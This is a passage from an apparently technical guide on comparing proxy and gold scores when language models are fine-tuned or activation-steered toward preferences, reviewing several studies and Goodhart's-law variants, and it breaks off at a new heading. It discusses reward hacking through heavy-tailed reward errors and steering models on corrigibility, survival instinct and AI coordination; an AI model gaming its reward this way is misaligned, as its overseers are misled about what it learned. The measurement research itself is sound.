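The companion plot shows each checkpoint as a point, with proxy gain on the horizontal axis and gold gain on the vertical axis. It has no axis for pressure, but a line joins the points in training order. For the invented run, the line starts at (0, 0), rises through (0.12, 0.06) and (0.21, 0.11) to (0.28, 0.12), then falls through (0.32, 0.09) to (0.34, 0.05).

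The slope of the line is the change in gold agreement per point of trained accuracy. It is about 0.5 over the first 100 steps, so agreement rises one point as accuracy rises two. Between steps 400 and 800 it is −2, so agreement falls four points as accuracy rises another two. A diagonal line from the origin marks equal gains in the two scores, and the vertical distance from a checkpoint to that diagonal is the proxy-gold gap.

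A second run with half the learning rate might pass through the same pairs of proxy and gold scores in twice as many steps. Its curves against training steps would be stretched, but its gold-against-proxy curve would be identical to the first run's. If two runs differ on the gold-against-proxy plot, they have different gold scores at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues used this plot to compare best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning.

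The plot doesn't show time, so a team still needs the curve against steps to decide when to stop. It is also hard to read once accuracy stops rising, because the later points stack in a vertical line. Replacing accuracy with the choice margin spreads them out, as long as the model keeps most of its probability on the letters.

### Survey training tested before and after

Nie and colleagues lowered one value at a time by fine-tuning on survey ratings, and they report only endpoint scores. They trained each copy for at most ten passes through the data, stopping sooner if improvement stalled, and tested one checkpoint per value.

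Their results do allow a rough comparison of gold and proxy scores, although each point is a separate edit, not a later stage of the same one. In Qwen3 8B, ratings for security fell by 3.0 points and verdicts on the Reddit conflicts shifted by 60.7 in the expected direction. Ratings for benevolence fell by more, 3.5 points, but verdicts shifted by only 14.0. Across the seven values with enough posts, Nie and colleagues' figures give a correlation between the two changes of about 0.0 for Qwen3 8B, 0.3 for Falcon3 7B and 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Seven values are too few for a precise estimate, but a larger drop on the survey didn't guarantee a larger shift in verdicts.

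The effect on verdicts also depended on the direction and method of training. Training the copies to rate a value 6 instead of 1 moved verdicts the intended way by only 0.6 to 3.6 on average, compared with 5.0 to 18.3 for the opposite edit. The models already rated most values highly, so there was less room to raise them. Training with DPO on pairs of statements for and against each value had almost no effect on the verdicts of two models and moved those of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.6 in the wrong direction.

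The verdicts are still a choice among three fixed labels. To test something closer to action, Nie and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which the model picks actions and is told to complete achievements and collect points. Copies trained to value achievement less scored lower than the control copies, by 7.3 for Qwen3 8B, 3.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 9.6 for Falcon3 7B. This is consistent with the edit, but a model that had become worse at playing would also score lower. In comparison, when copies were trained to value power less, scores rose by 6.6 for Qwen but fell by 2.2 for Llama and 5.2 for Falcon. The two edits lowered Llama's score by similar amounts, so much of the effect may have little to do with achievement. The evidence from Qwen is stronger because the two edits moved its score in opposite directions.

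Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found much less transfer, but they changed the models with prompts instead of training. They gave 12 models an agreeable persona, then a personality questionnaire and a test of sycophancy. In that test, each model answered a moral dilemma twice, the second time after seeing a conflicting opinion from the user, and a changed answer counted as sycophantic. They then used a regression to predict from each score whether a model had the persona. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for sycophancy. Other wordings of the persona gave sycophancy coefficients of up to 0.32, some statistically significant. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

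Comparing 3.95 with 0.03 exaggerates the difference, because the questionnaire regression included six traits at once and the behavioural regression included only one score. Sycophancy may also be a poor gold measure here. Han and colleagues chose it because agreeable people tend to give way to others, but a model could adopt a warmer manner without changing its answer to a dilemma. Like the survey edits, the experiment has only endpoints, with and without the persona.

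In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) plotted political preferences against the mixture of opinions in the training data rather than against training steps. They fine-tuned models on survey questions that pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently, and varied each group's share of the answers in increments of ten percentage points. Each point on their curves is a fully trained model. On questions that the training data covered, models favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data when they answered directly, but stayed close to the mixture when they reasoned first. On questions that the data didn't cover, the preference shifted less and levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

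All these questions use the same multiple-choice format, so the uncovered ones are held-out items and don't provide a gold score. The difference between direct and reasoned answers still shows that a small change in how a model answers can change how strong an edit appears. If a team switched reasoning on partway through its checkpoints, the switch would create a false bend in both curves.

### An experiment that follows both scores

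Dierking and colleagues followed both kinds of score through training. They used 2,953 two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, each with two opposing sides, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each side, using the options that expressed that side. They held out a third of the questions on most topics and every question about work and family.

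At each checkpoint they recorded how often the model chose the trained side in held-out A/B questions. At some checkpoints they also removed the options, had the model answer in its own words, and had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate the answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 most strongly favours the trained side. These ratings are a reasonable gold measure because the free answers were not in the fine-tuning data and picking the right letter can't raise their rating. However, the answers still concern the same sort of hypothetical decision as the training questions, and they show what the model would recommend rather than what it would do.

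For Llama-3.1, the gold score, which is the average rating, started at 4.00 because it combines copies trained towards opposite sides. It rose to 5.54 by update 48 and 5.90 by update 251, then levelled off, reaching 6.11 at update 1,314 and 6.09 at the end of training. The final dip of 0.02 is too small to count as a fall. The A/B score rose from 50% to nearly 100% within a small fraction of the first pass through the data and stayed there, so the gold score kept rising for a while after the A/B score had almost no room left to improve.

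The rating levels off at a high value. It ends about 70% of the way from balanced to the end of the scale, while the A/B score covers its full range. Most of this gap disappears when the edit is compared with an explicit instruction. The unedited model averaged only 6.28 when a prompt told it to take a particular side, and the edit moved the rating about 92% as far from balanced.

Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once, so they cannot estimate how much the plateau varies between seeds. The plateau also appears in an average of twelve separate edits, so a fall in some could cancel a rise in others. They repeated the experiment on political survey questions from the Pew Research Center, where the trained group's position reached 93% of held-out answers, but those results cover only multiple-choice questions.

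Other scores did fall. When the researchers told the models to take the side opposite to the one they had been trained on, compliance in free answers dropped from 6.28 before training to 4.89 after 1,314 updates and ended at 5.12. In A/B questions, the share on which a model followed instructions for either side fell from 88% to 0.9%. These declines are an unwanted side effect of the edit that doesn't show up in the A/B score or the ordinary free answers. They aren't overoptimization of the trained preference, because these scores don't measure it.

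The difference between the formats also suggests that the models had partly learned to pick the trained side in A/B questions regardless of what was asked. Late in training, they chose that side whatever the instruction, but when answering in their own words, they leaned the other way if asked to. They also got worse at identifying which option expressed a given view. The share of these questions they got right for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. Dierking and colleagues interpret this as the models losing the ability to recognize the opposing view, but a model that always picked the trained side would fail in the same way. Brief training on the identification questions raised the score to 94%, which suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge.

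In further runs, they trained Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning against a learned reward, weakening the KL penalty from run to run. The table shows the final models for three penalty weights. The last column is a rough recalculation that counts all free answers as balanced if the judge rejected them as malformed.

| Penalty weight | A/B choices for the trained side | Free-answer rating | Valid free answers | Rating with rejected answers as 4 |
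|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 4.42 | 93% | 4.4 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 5.50 | 86% | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 6.16 | 67% | 5.4 |

Between the last two settings, the A/B score barely changed while the free-answer rating rose by 0.66. The published rating excludes the third of the weaker-penalty model's answers that the judge rejected. If those answers count as balanced, the rise shrinks to less than 0.2, which makes it a less convincing reason to prefer the weaker penalty. A gold curve that averages only valid answers can keep rising while the model gives fewer of them, so the plot should also show the share of valid answers.

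## Plotting the two scores against steering strength

Steering does not require checkpoints, so a team can choose any strength and immediately score the model on both measures. The horizontal axis is hard to compare across models, however, because a multiplier of 2 can have a mild effect on one model and make another produce gibberish.

### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds a direction from pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but they end with opposite answers. In the poverty example, one text ends with the answer that chooses poverty relief and the other with the answer that chooses the money. The model reads both, and the researcher records its activations after layer $\ell$ at the position of the answer. If $h^+_{i,\ell}$ and $h^-_{i,\ell}$ are the activations for pair $i$,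 the direction is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^+_{i,\ell} - h^-_{i,\ell}\right).$$

While the model generates its answer, the researcher adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the activations at the same layer. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the first kind of answer and a negative one towards the second.

Subtraction removes most of what the two texts share, including the question, but the remaining difference can contain more than a preference. If the poverty option were always "A", the direction would partly push the model towards the letter "A", so the team should alternate the letters. Even then, the direction comes from A/B questions, so the A/B score counts as the trained score although nobody has trained the model.

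### Relative strength

The direction $v_\ell$ is longer for some behaviours and layers than for others. The activations themselves also differ in size between layers and models, so the same addition can be large in one place and trivial in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, corrects for both. Raj first rescales the directions for different behaviours to a common length within each layer, then divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the unsteered activations there:

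$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{r_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_\ell\rVert.$$

If the direction has length 4 and $\alpha = 1$, the relative strength $\eta$ is 0.20 at a layer where activations have an average length of 20, but 0.05 at a layer where their average length is 80.

Published steering multipliers differ widely between models. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish at strengths above 0.4. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, needed maximum strengths between 13 and 4,096, depending on the model. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the strength that gave half the full effect varied by a factor of 479. Dividing each strength by the typical activation length reduced that factor to 22, or to 2.7 with Gemma-3-12B excluded.

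Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee an equal effect. In one test, Raj held relative strength at 0.20 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the scores for others. The average change was 0.036 at about 42% of the models' depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The formula also describes only one layer at a time, whereas Frising and Balcells steered every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt. A team should therefore report which layers and tokens it steers along with $\eta$.

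### What a sweep should include

A sweep measures both scores at a series of strengths above and below zero. Raj used nine strengths, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Negative strengths are a useful check because subtracting a direction that carries a preference should lower the score. If positive and negative strengths move the score the same way, the more likely cause is a general disturbance of the model.

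The point at zero steering strength should use the same prompt as the steered runs. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, used steering to replace a writing task that comes before a survey. Leaving out the task, without any steering, raised one score by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. If Fan had compared the steered runs only with the original prompt, that rise would have looked like an effect of steering.

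Random directions of equal length show how much any push of that size would change the behaviour score. Raj tested 20 of them at each of 109 chosen settings. On average, they changed the score by almost nothing, while the real directions raised it by 12 points. The random average is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so even large effects would tend to cancel. The spread is more informative, and Raj's figures for each model imply that the real direction scored above the 97.5th percentile of its random directions at 96% of the settings.

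The model may be insensitive to most random directions, which would make equal length a lenient test. Raj therefore also scaled random directions until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did, as measured by KL divergence. The real direction still beat the 97.5th percentile at 84% of the settings. All these controls used two-option questions. The gold score needs its own random controls, because steering in any direction at that strength might also change how a model writes a spending plan.

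*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends setting the range by finding the largest strength at which the model's output has not clearly degenerated, and searching only below it. Signs of degeneration include putting nearly all the probability on a few tokens and giving much the same output whatever the prompt. The sweep should therefore record the share of valid answers at each strength.

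The theory behind this advice also suggests that weak steering does little damage. As Pinto summarizes it, the model's average prediction error on its training text has no first-order response to steering, so the error grows roughly with the square of the strength. If the gold score gains $a\eta$ from the preference and loses $b\eta^2$ to damage, it peaks at $\eta = a/(2b)$. This is only a rough expectation, because the theory concerns a simplified model and doesn't link prediction error to any gold score.

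### Why forced-choice curves move in steps

Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the directions in its activations that best predicted the characters' scores. To test the direction for extraversion, they steered the model along it and asked it to pick the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted and five introverted ones. The share of extraverted picks jumped at a few unevenly spaced steering strengths and stayed level in between.

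A choice between options changes only when one overtakes another. Suppose that a question starts with a choice margin of $m_0$ and each unit of strength adds $k$. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the answer flips at

$$\alpha = -\frac{m_0}{k}.$$

With $k = 1$ and three questions whose margins start at −0.5, −0.8 and −3, the answers flip at strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 3. Between 0.8 and 3, accuracy stays at two out of three, although every margin grows by 2.2. A team could mistake this for a plateau. Using several hundred questions smooths the curve because their starting margins differ. Scoring the probability of the target option instead of the choice also smooths it.

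*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gets a finer score from a model's choices by recording a switching point, the amount at which the model changes its decision in a lottery or ultimatum game. To reach a desired switching point, the researchers try a few widely spaced steering strengths, then repeatedly halve the range. This works only while the score moves steadily in one direction. Because the search uses the switching point to set the strength, the switching point is part of the edit and can't serve as the gold score.

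They also report that an internal probe followed the intended change. A probe scores an activation $x$ by its product with a fixed vector $w$, and after steering at the same layer that product is

$$w\cdot(x+\alpha v) = w\cdot x + \alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

A probe at the steered layer is a poor gold measure because its score must rise with $\alpha$ if $w$ and $v$ point in similar directions, regardless of how the model behaves.

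Frising and Balcells measured the forced choice across a range of steering strengths, but they did not score free answers. They read examples of the steered model's open-ended writing and saw little effect. Steering also had no visible effect on the forced choice when the prompt described an extraverted character. A team comparing the two scores should therefore keep any such description the same for both.

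### Half the effect and the whole effect

A dose-response fit describes a curve by where it rises and how high it gets. Pinto used a four-parameter logistic curve, whose usual form is

$$R(\eta) = R_0 + (R_{\max}-R_0)\,\frac{\eta^{h}}{\eta^{h}+m^{h}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the score without steering, $R_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, and $h$ is the steepness. The half-effect strength $m$ is the value of $\eta$ at which the score has made half of its total change.

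In an invented sweep, A/B accuracy has risen by 17.5 points and agreement in spending plans by 3.5 at a relative strength of 0.05. The plans may need stronger steering, with a half-effect strength of 0.15 and a maximum gain of 35 points, so the gold score would lag behind the proxy. Or they may respond as early as the A/B answers, with a half-effect strength of 0.05 but a maximum gain of only 7 points, and no increase in strength would then close the gap. If $h = 2$, both curves pass through 3.5 points at 0.05, but at 0.30 the first has reached 28 points and the second 6.8.

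Pinto's experiments show that measuring at a single strength can mislead. They compared steering in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works over several turns and calls simulated tools. For one behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent setting. In Gemma-3-12B it fell from 2,320 to 1,434. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though this increase was no longer statistically clear when Pinto left out the highest strengths. The fitted maximums in the two settings differed by no more than 0.013 for every usable pair of curves. But in the Qwen case, the ratio between the effects in the two settings ranged from 0.84 to 10, depending on the strength at which Pinto measured it.

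Pinto fits a curve only when there are at least five strengths that cover a fourfold range or more and fall on both sides of the midpoint. Those rules don't prevent every mistake. In one OLMo-2-7B case, which Pinto excluded, the effect in the agent setting rose to nearly 1 at a strength of 30, where only 23% of the outputs were coherent, and was back near zero at 43, where only 1% were. The fitted curve mainly followed the collapse and put the half-effect strength at 37, which was 20 units above the chat value. The effect first reached one half at 3.6 units below the chat value.

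A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so a team that suspects the gold score peaks shouldn't fit a logistic curve to the whole sweep. The team can fit the curve to the rising part and test for the fall separately, using paired differences in gold score between two steering strengths.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, summarized their curves with straight lines. They steered 14 models towards five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Scores on a moral questionnaire changed almost in proportion to relative strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. However, they had chosen which layer to steer in each model by its dose-response curve, a method that favours regular results. Mistral-7B's slope was 0.13 before instruction training and 2.62 afterwards, another sign that equal relative strengths can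 have different effects.

Steering by Yu and colleagues also shifted answers to a questionnaire about values and a question about political ideology, while the model's general ability held steady at relative strengths up to 0.20. These questions cover different subjects, so they test more than held-out items do. But they all ask the model to rate or place itself, so a model that had learned only to describe itself differently would pass. A straight line also has no maximum and can't show whether the scores would level off under stronger steering.

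### Free answers under a capability budget

Raj asked how far a team can steer before a model loses too much general ability. The experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- survival instinct
- preference for immediate reward
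- coordination with other AI systems

Each question offered one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The score was the probability of the answer that showed it, as a share of the two answers' combined probability, averaged over the questions.

For each model and behaviour, Raj built the directions from one set of questions and chose the layer using a second, without looking at general ability. To choose the strength, Raj measured accuracy on tests of academic knowledge, science and common sense, and set a maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength qualified if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within that limit on all three tests. Raj chose the qualifying strength with the largest gain in the behaviour and fixed it before testing on new questions.

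The gains carried over almost fully to the new questions, averaging 12.4 points there and 12.5 on the questions used for selection. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains across the 109 settings was 0.945. General ability was less dependable, as the table shows. A setting passed if both its gain and its ability budget held up on the new questions.

| Budget | Settings with any steering, of 56 | Passed on new questions |
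|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The low figure for the 1-point budget doesn't prove steering did harm. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half of them for the better. The true loss is zero, but the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, or about 0.6 points, and the interval reaches down to −1.1, so a harmless setting could easily fail the 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that wide intervals may explain some of the failures.

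Staying within a budget on three tests did little to prevent losses on other measures. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, though with only 64 problems the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. Stronger steering generally increased prediction error more, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the size of the increase.

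For three behaviours, Raj also collected free-form answers to 24 prompts per model at three steering strengths: one negative, zero and one positive. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, and was not told which model or strength had produced it.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
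| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Raj plots 95% intervals for these averages without giving their values, but a rough calculation shows which changes exceed the margin of error. Each average covers about 90 answers, so if the difference between a steered and an unsteered answer has a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin is about 0.2. But all four models answered the same 24 prompts, and if they reacted identically to each prompt, the margin would be 0.4. The changes in sycophancy, −0.94 and +0.48, exceed both margins. The drop of 0.11 in refusal under positive steering exceeds neither, so it is safe to conclude that steering didn't raise refusal, but there is no good evidence that it lowered it. The rise of 0.22 in hallucination is borderline.

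Hallucination is the most instructive case because the effect carried over to new questions much better than to a new format. The same settings moved answers to TruthfulQA, a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, in the intended direction in seven of eight tests, with intervals that excluded zero in all seven. Those questions came from another source but still offered two options.

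Raj tested free answers at only one strength per sign, so those results can't show overoptimization. Refusal in free answers might have risen under weaker steering and then fallen as steering got stronger, or steering might never have affected it.

### Three measures at every strength

Fan comes closest to plotting a proxy and other measures together, though the target was an emotional state rather than a preference. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer surveys as 100 people. In the original study, participants first wrote about a time they felt grateful or about their morning routine. Fan skipped the writing and steered the model along the average difference between the two kinds of text. A second experiment contrasted lacking control with having it.

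The first measure in each experiment was a direct question about the target state. Fan had used it in a small pilot to choose the steering strengths, so it resembles a trained score. The second measure was closely related to the state and the third only distantly. All three used a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages below exclude invalid answers.

| Experiment | Strength | Valid answers | Target state | Close measure | Distant measure |
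|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0 | 100% | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 |
| | 1.8 | 100% | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 |
| | 2.5 | 100% | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 |
| | 3.2 | 97% | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 |
| | 3.9 | 72% | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 |
| Lack of control | 0 | 97% | 4.25 | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| | 1.8 | 97% | 3.14 | 3.59 | 5.28 |
| | 2.5 | 93% | 2.92 | 3.73 | 5.22 |
| | 3.2 | 91% | 2.86 | 4.06 | 5.20 |
| | 3.9 | 77% | 2.39 | 4.49 | 4.75 |

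In the gratitude experiment, the close measure, a feeling of being moved and uplifted, rose as much as gratitude did. The distant measure, concern for people hurt by tariffs, was higher with steering than without it at every strength, and clearly higher at all but 2.5. The second experiment aimed to reduce the sense of control, so a lower score on the target state is the intended result. Fatigue rose steadily. The wish for predictability barely changed until the highest strength, where it fell by about half a point.

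That fall is suspicious because steering the other way, towards being in control, also lowered the measure, by 0.55. If the direction represented a sense of control, steering one way should have raised the measure and steering the other way should have lowered it. Fan tested only one negative strength and no random directions, so it remains plausible that steering lowered the measure by disturbing the model generally.

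The rise in the close measures is also weaker evidence than it appears. The model answered the whole survey in one response, so high ratings for gratitude could have made high ratings on later items more likely. In the gratitude experiment, a higher number meant more of the feeling on every item, so a drift towards 7 would have raised all three scores. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, because one score fell while another rose and some items were reverse-scored. But its fatigue items were about describing a past event, which the steered model had not done.

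The steering strength needed to match the effect of the original writing task also differed between measures. For gratitude it was about 2.7, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 2.8. The close measure reached its post-writing level at a strength of 1.8, and at 2.5 it was 0.78 points above that level. Steering calibrated on one measure can therefore be too strong for another.

Together, the steering studies contain many curves but few that follow two different kinds of measure:

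| Study | Choices or ratings | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Full curve | Free answers, read but not scored |
| Pinto | Full curves in chat | The same behaviour in an agent setting, also full curves |
| Yu and colleagues | Slopes fitted over several strengths | Slopes on other questionnaires |
| Raj | Nine-point curves for selection, chosen strengths on new questions | Free answers at one strength per sign |
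| Fan | Curve with zero and four positive strengths | Two further ratings at the same strengths |

### How dropping invalid answers hides a decline

When an A/B score compares only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, as in Raj's tests, even a damaged model gets a score. But the model may fail to produce a spending plan, so the gold curve covers only the requests it could still answer.

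Let $s$ be the share of valid answers and $G$ the average gain among them. If an invalid answer counts as no gain, the gain over all questions is

$$G_{\text{all}} = s\,G.$$

In Fan's gratitude experiment, the published gain, which averages only valid answers, grew from 1.87 to 2.34 points between the two highest strengths. Valid answers fell from 97% to 72% over the same range, so if invalid answers count as zero gain, the average over all answers fell from $0.97 \times 1.87 = 1.81$ to $0.72 \times 2.34 = 1.68$. Feelings of being moved showed the same reversal, with the gain over all answers falling from 1.98 to 1.80. In the other experiment, the gain in fatigue over all answers still rose, from 1.28 to 1.42, so that result doesn't depend on leaving out invalid answers.

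These shares are probably higher than they were at the first attempt. When an answer was invalid, Fan had the model try again, up to two attempts in the gratitude experiment and three in the other, and retrying could only add valid answers.

Counting an invalid answer as no gain suits a developer who needs a usable plan every time. For someone who wants to know whether steering changed the preference, the missing answers are unknown, so it is more honest to report bounds. Raj removed all three answers to a prompt if any of them failed to end. For refusal, this removed 7 of the 96 sets, all because Llama 3.1 didn't stop writing under negative steering. Among the remaining 89, negative steering lowered the refusal score by an average of 0.37. If all seven missing sets had shown the largest possible rise, 4 points, the average drop would have been about 0.05. If they had shown the largest possible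 fall, it would have been about 0.63. The average score therefore fell under either assumption, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Comparing only the questions with valid answers at both strengths stops the average from shifting just because harder questions have dropped out, but it still ignores the questions on which steering broke the model. Frising and Balcells show invalid picks as a grey region in their plots, which makes the loss visible at every strength. A team can also plot the gain over all questions alongside its gold curve. If the average among valid answers keeps rising while that gain turns down, stronger steering is producing better plans, but less often.

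## The four Goodhart variants and the curve each predicts

An A/B score can run ahead of the gold score for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal:

- **Regressional:** the measure contains noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise.
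- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones.
- **Causal:** someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with goals of its own games the measure.

Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when someone only selects among existing cases. A causal failure requires an intervention, and an adversarial one requires a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant define the four variants without referring to training runs, so most of the curves that the variants suggest for a preference edit are inferences.

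### Regressional: part of the gain is luck

Suppose a team fine-tunes 100 copies of a model on the same A/B questions, changing only the random seed, and keeps the copy with the highest score. That copy probably favours poverty relief more than most of the others. Its score probably also reflects some luck on the test questions, which won't carry over to spending plans.

In the simplest model, a copy's proxy score $P$ is its gold score $G$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a copy with proxy score $p$ is

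$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P=p] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \big(p-\mathbb{E}[G]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Gao and colleagues prove this formula in their paper on reward models. They also show that it holds approximately for other kinds of noise if the noise stays within a narrow range.

If the gold scores and the noise both average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A proxy gain of 3 then comes with an expected gold gain of 2. The best of 100 copies would typically have a proxy gain of about 3. The best of 10,000 would have a proxy gain of about 4.7 and an expected gold gain of 3.1.

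On the gold-against-proxy plot, these points lie on a straight line with a slope of two thirds. Gold keeps rising, but always by a third less than the proxy. If the team measures both scores in standard deviations, the slope equals their correlation across copies, which is 0.82 here. If gold rises much more slowly than this correlation predicts, that suggests noise isn't the only problem.

The formula applies directly to a choice among seeds, checkpoints or steering directions. It is only a rough guide to training, which changes a model step by step instead of picking from a random set of candidates.

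Garrabrant's post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this variant the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. The copy with the highest proxy score is still the best choice, and the team only has to expect it to be less good than its score suggests. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this variant hardly resembles the failure that the original law described. The objection is reasonable, since a predictable shortfall does little harm.

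### When the noise has heavy tails

The straight line depends on very large errors being rare enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, or formally, if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(Z>x)=\infty \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when the proxy's errors have this property. They assumed that the errors are independent of the gold score, that the tail of the errors is much heavier than that of the gold score, and that it meets a slightly stronger condition than the one above. If someone then keeps only the cases with a proxy score of at least $t$ and keeps raising $t$, the average gold score returns to where it started:

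$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[G \mid G+Z\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[G].$$

A very high score then most likely comes from one enormous error rather than from a good model with some luck. The errors are independent of the gold score, so models with enormous errors are no better than average.

As a rough illustration, suppose gold scores follow a standard normal distribution and a trick adds 10 to the A/B score of one copy in 100. The other copies have no error. Copies with A/B scores above 1.5 have an average gold score of 1.68. Above 3 the average is only 0.39, and above 4 it is 0.01, because nearly all the remaining copies benefited from the trick. The average would start to rise again with a threshold above 10, since no error exceeds 10. With a true heavy tail, larger errors are always possible and the average gold score doesn't recover.

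In this setting the gold score can fall back to its starting level but not below it, because whatever the noise, a copy with a higher gold score is at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a lower score. Independent noise therefore can't explain a gold score that falls well below its starting level.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy rewards have a heavy tail under the original policy, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original. Suppose that one response in a million receives a mistaken reward of 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. The other responses barely change, so their quality stays about the same.

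If errors are independent of the gold score and have a light enough tail, however, selecting ever higher proxy scores raises the gold score without limit, assuming that gold scores have no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that normal errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal's make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

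Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched specifically for high-reward text. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, but they don't show that the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't.

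The theorem's limiting result cannot hold for a bounded reward, so in a preference edit it could apply to the choice margin but not to accuracy. Using accuracy as the proxy could still produce a similar fall over the range a team explores, if a trick lifted a few copies to 100% while the better copies scored 90%.

### Extremal: the relation breaks far from the start

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, the relation between measure and goal is the same everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. For example, a curve can look straight over a short range and bend further out. In the second, the relation itself changes. An instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit may read too low above it, so the relation between its readings and damage changes.

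Preference edits could fail in either way. Among lightly edited models, those that choose poverty relief more often might also write better plans, and a team might assume that the pattern will hold under longer training. Strong steering is more likely to change the relation between the two scores, because it pushes activations outside their usual range. In both cases, the gold score rises at first, then falls or at least stops rising.

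*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example of how a real correlation can produce such a fall. Each possible model is a point on a plane, with its proxy score on one axis and its gold score on the other. For illustration, suppose the two scores correlate at 0.8 and no model lies more than 5 units from the centre. Models with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold score of about 2.4. At a proxy score of 4.5, no model can have a gold score above 2.2, and at 5 the gold score must be zero. Models near the edge are so rare that they hardly affect the overall correlation, so a team that measured it before the edit would get no warning.

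*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A team can use the models it already has to estimate the noise in its A/B score, but not to learn where the relation between proxy and gold scores will break, so an extremal failure is harder to anticipate.

### The two coefficients in the reward-model law

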